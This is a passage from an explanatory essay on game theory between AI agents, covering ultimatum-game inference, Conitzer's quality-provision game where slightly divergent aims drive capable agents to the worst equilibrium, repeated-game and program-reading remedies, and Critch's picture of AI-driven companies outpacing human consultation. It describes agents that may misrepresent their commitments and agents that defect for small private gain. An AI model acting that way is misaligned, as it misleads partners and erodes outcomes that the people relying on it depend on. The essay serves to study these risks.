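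Now the agent plays a single round with this Responder. If the Responder cared only about its reputation, it should accept $1. If it is committed, it will refuse. An agent that gives probability *p* to the reputation explanation expects 9*p* dollars if it offers $1, and is certain to get $6 if it offers $4. It should make the low offer if *p* is more than two thirds. More rounds like the earlier repeated ones won't change *p*, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in them.

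A capable agent would realise that its data can't settle the matter and look for evidence elsewhere, such as how the Responder behaved in earlier one-off deals. It could also ask the Responder, but the Responder gains by claiming to be committed whether or not it is, so the agent would learn little from the answer. The archaeologist has no motive to mislead her own agent. If the agent can't tell whether she rejected a chart because of the colours or the data, it can ask her and generally believe the answer. An agent whose partner has different aims therefore loses one of the easiest ways to correct its model of that partner.

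### Aims that are almost the same

Even a slight difference in aims can have large effects. Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, a set of lecture slides, describes two agents that each provide part of a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, and the service as a whole is only as good as its worse part. Both agents care mainly about overall quality, but each has a small incentive to be the one that provides the worse part. These are the payoffs for the three highest levels:

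| | Second agent: 100 | Second agent: 90 | Second agent: 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: 100** | 111, 111 | 90, 112 | 80, 102 |
| **First agent: 90** | 112, 90 | 101, 101 | 80, 102 |
| **First agent: 80** | 102, 80 | 102, 80 | 91, 91 |

If both choose 100, either can gain one point by dropping to 90. The other then does best to drop to 80, and the same reasoning applies at every level. Neither can gain by changing their choice alone only when both choose 0, where each gets 11 instead of the 111 they would get if both chose 100.

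The incentive is larger than it looks. In Conitzer's payoffs, each agent gets the overall quality, plus 22 if its own part is worse or 11 if the parts are equal. When the parts are equal, an agent that drops one step therefore raises its bonus by 11 and lowers the overall quality by 10. If the bonus were 18 instead of 22, with 9 for a tie, dropping a step would lower the agent's payoff by one point, and both choosing 100 would be an equilibrium. With finer steps, though, a smaller bonus would have the same effect as the original one. Regan pointed out that if the aims were exactly the same, the best combination would always be an equilibrium.

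Better reasoning can make the outcome worse here. Conitzer asks whether people's cognitive limits sometimes protect them from such tragedies. Two agents that are better than people at finding best responses would follow the argument all the way to zero, but two people might stop before then.

Agents that expect to meet again can do better. Suppose each provides top quality until the other fails to, and then provides the worst quality forever. Dropping to 90 gains 1 point now and loses 100 in every later round. Neither agent gains by cheating if the chance of another round is at least 1 in 101. If the agents can read each other's programs, they may cooperate even if they meet only once. Conitzer describes a program that cooperates only if the other agent is running the same code.

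These remedies are harder to apply in the economy that Critch described to Christiano, where competition pushes companies to move too fast for consultation. Each company gains a little by moving faster than the others, much as each of Conitzer's agents gains by dropping one step. With thousands of companies, it is hard to tell who broke an agreement, and slowing the whole economy to punish one company would hurt the rest. Even if aligned AI executives warned their boards, as Christiano expected, the boards would still need an enforceable agreement with their competitors.
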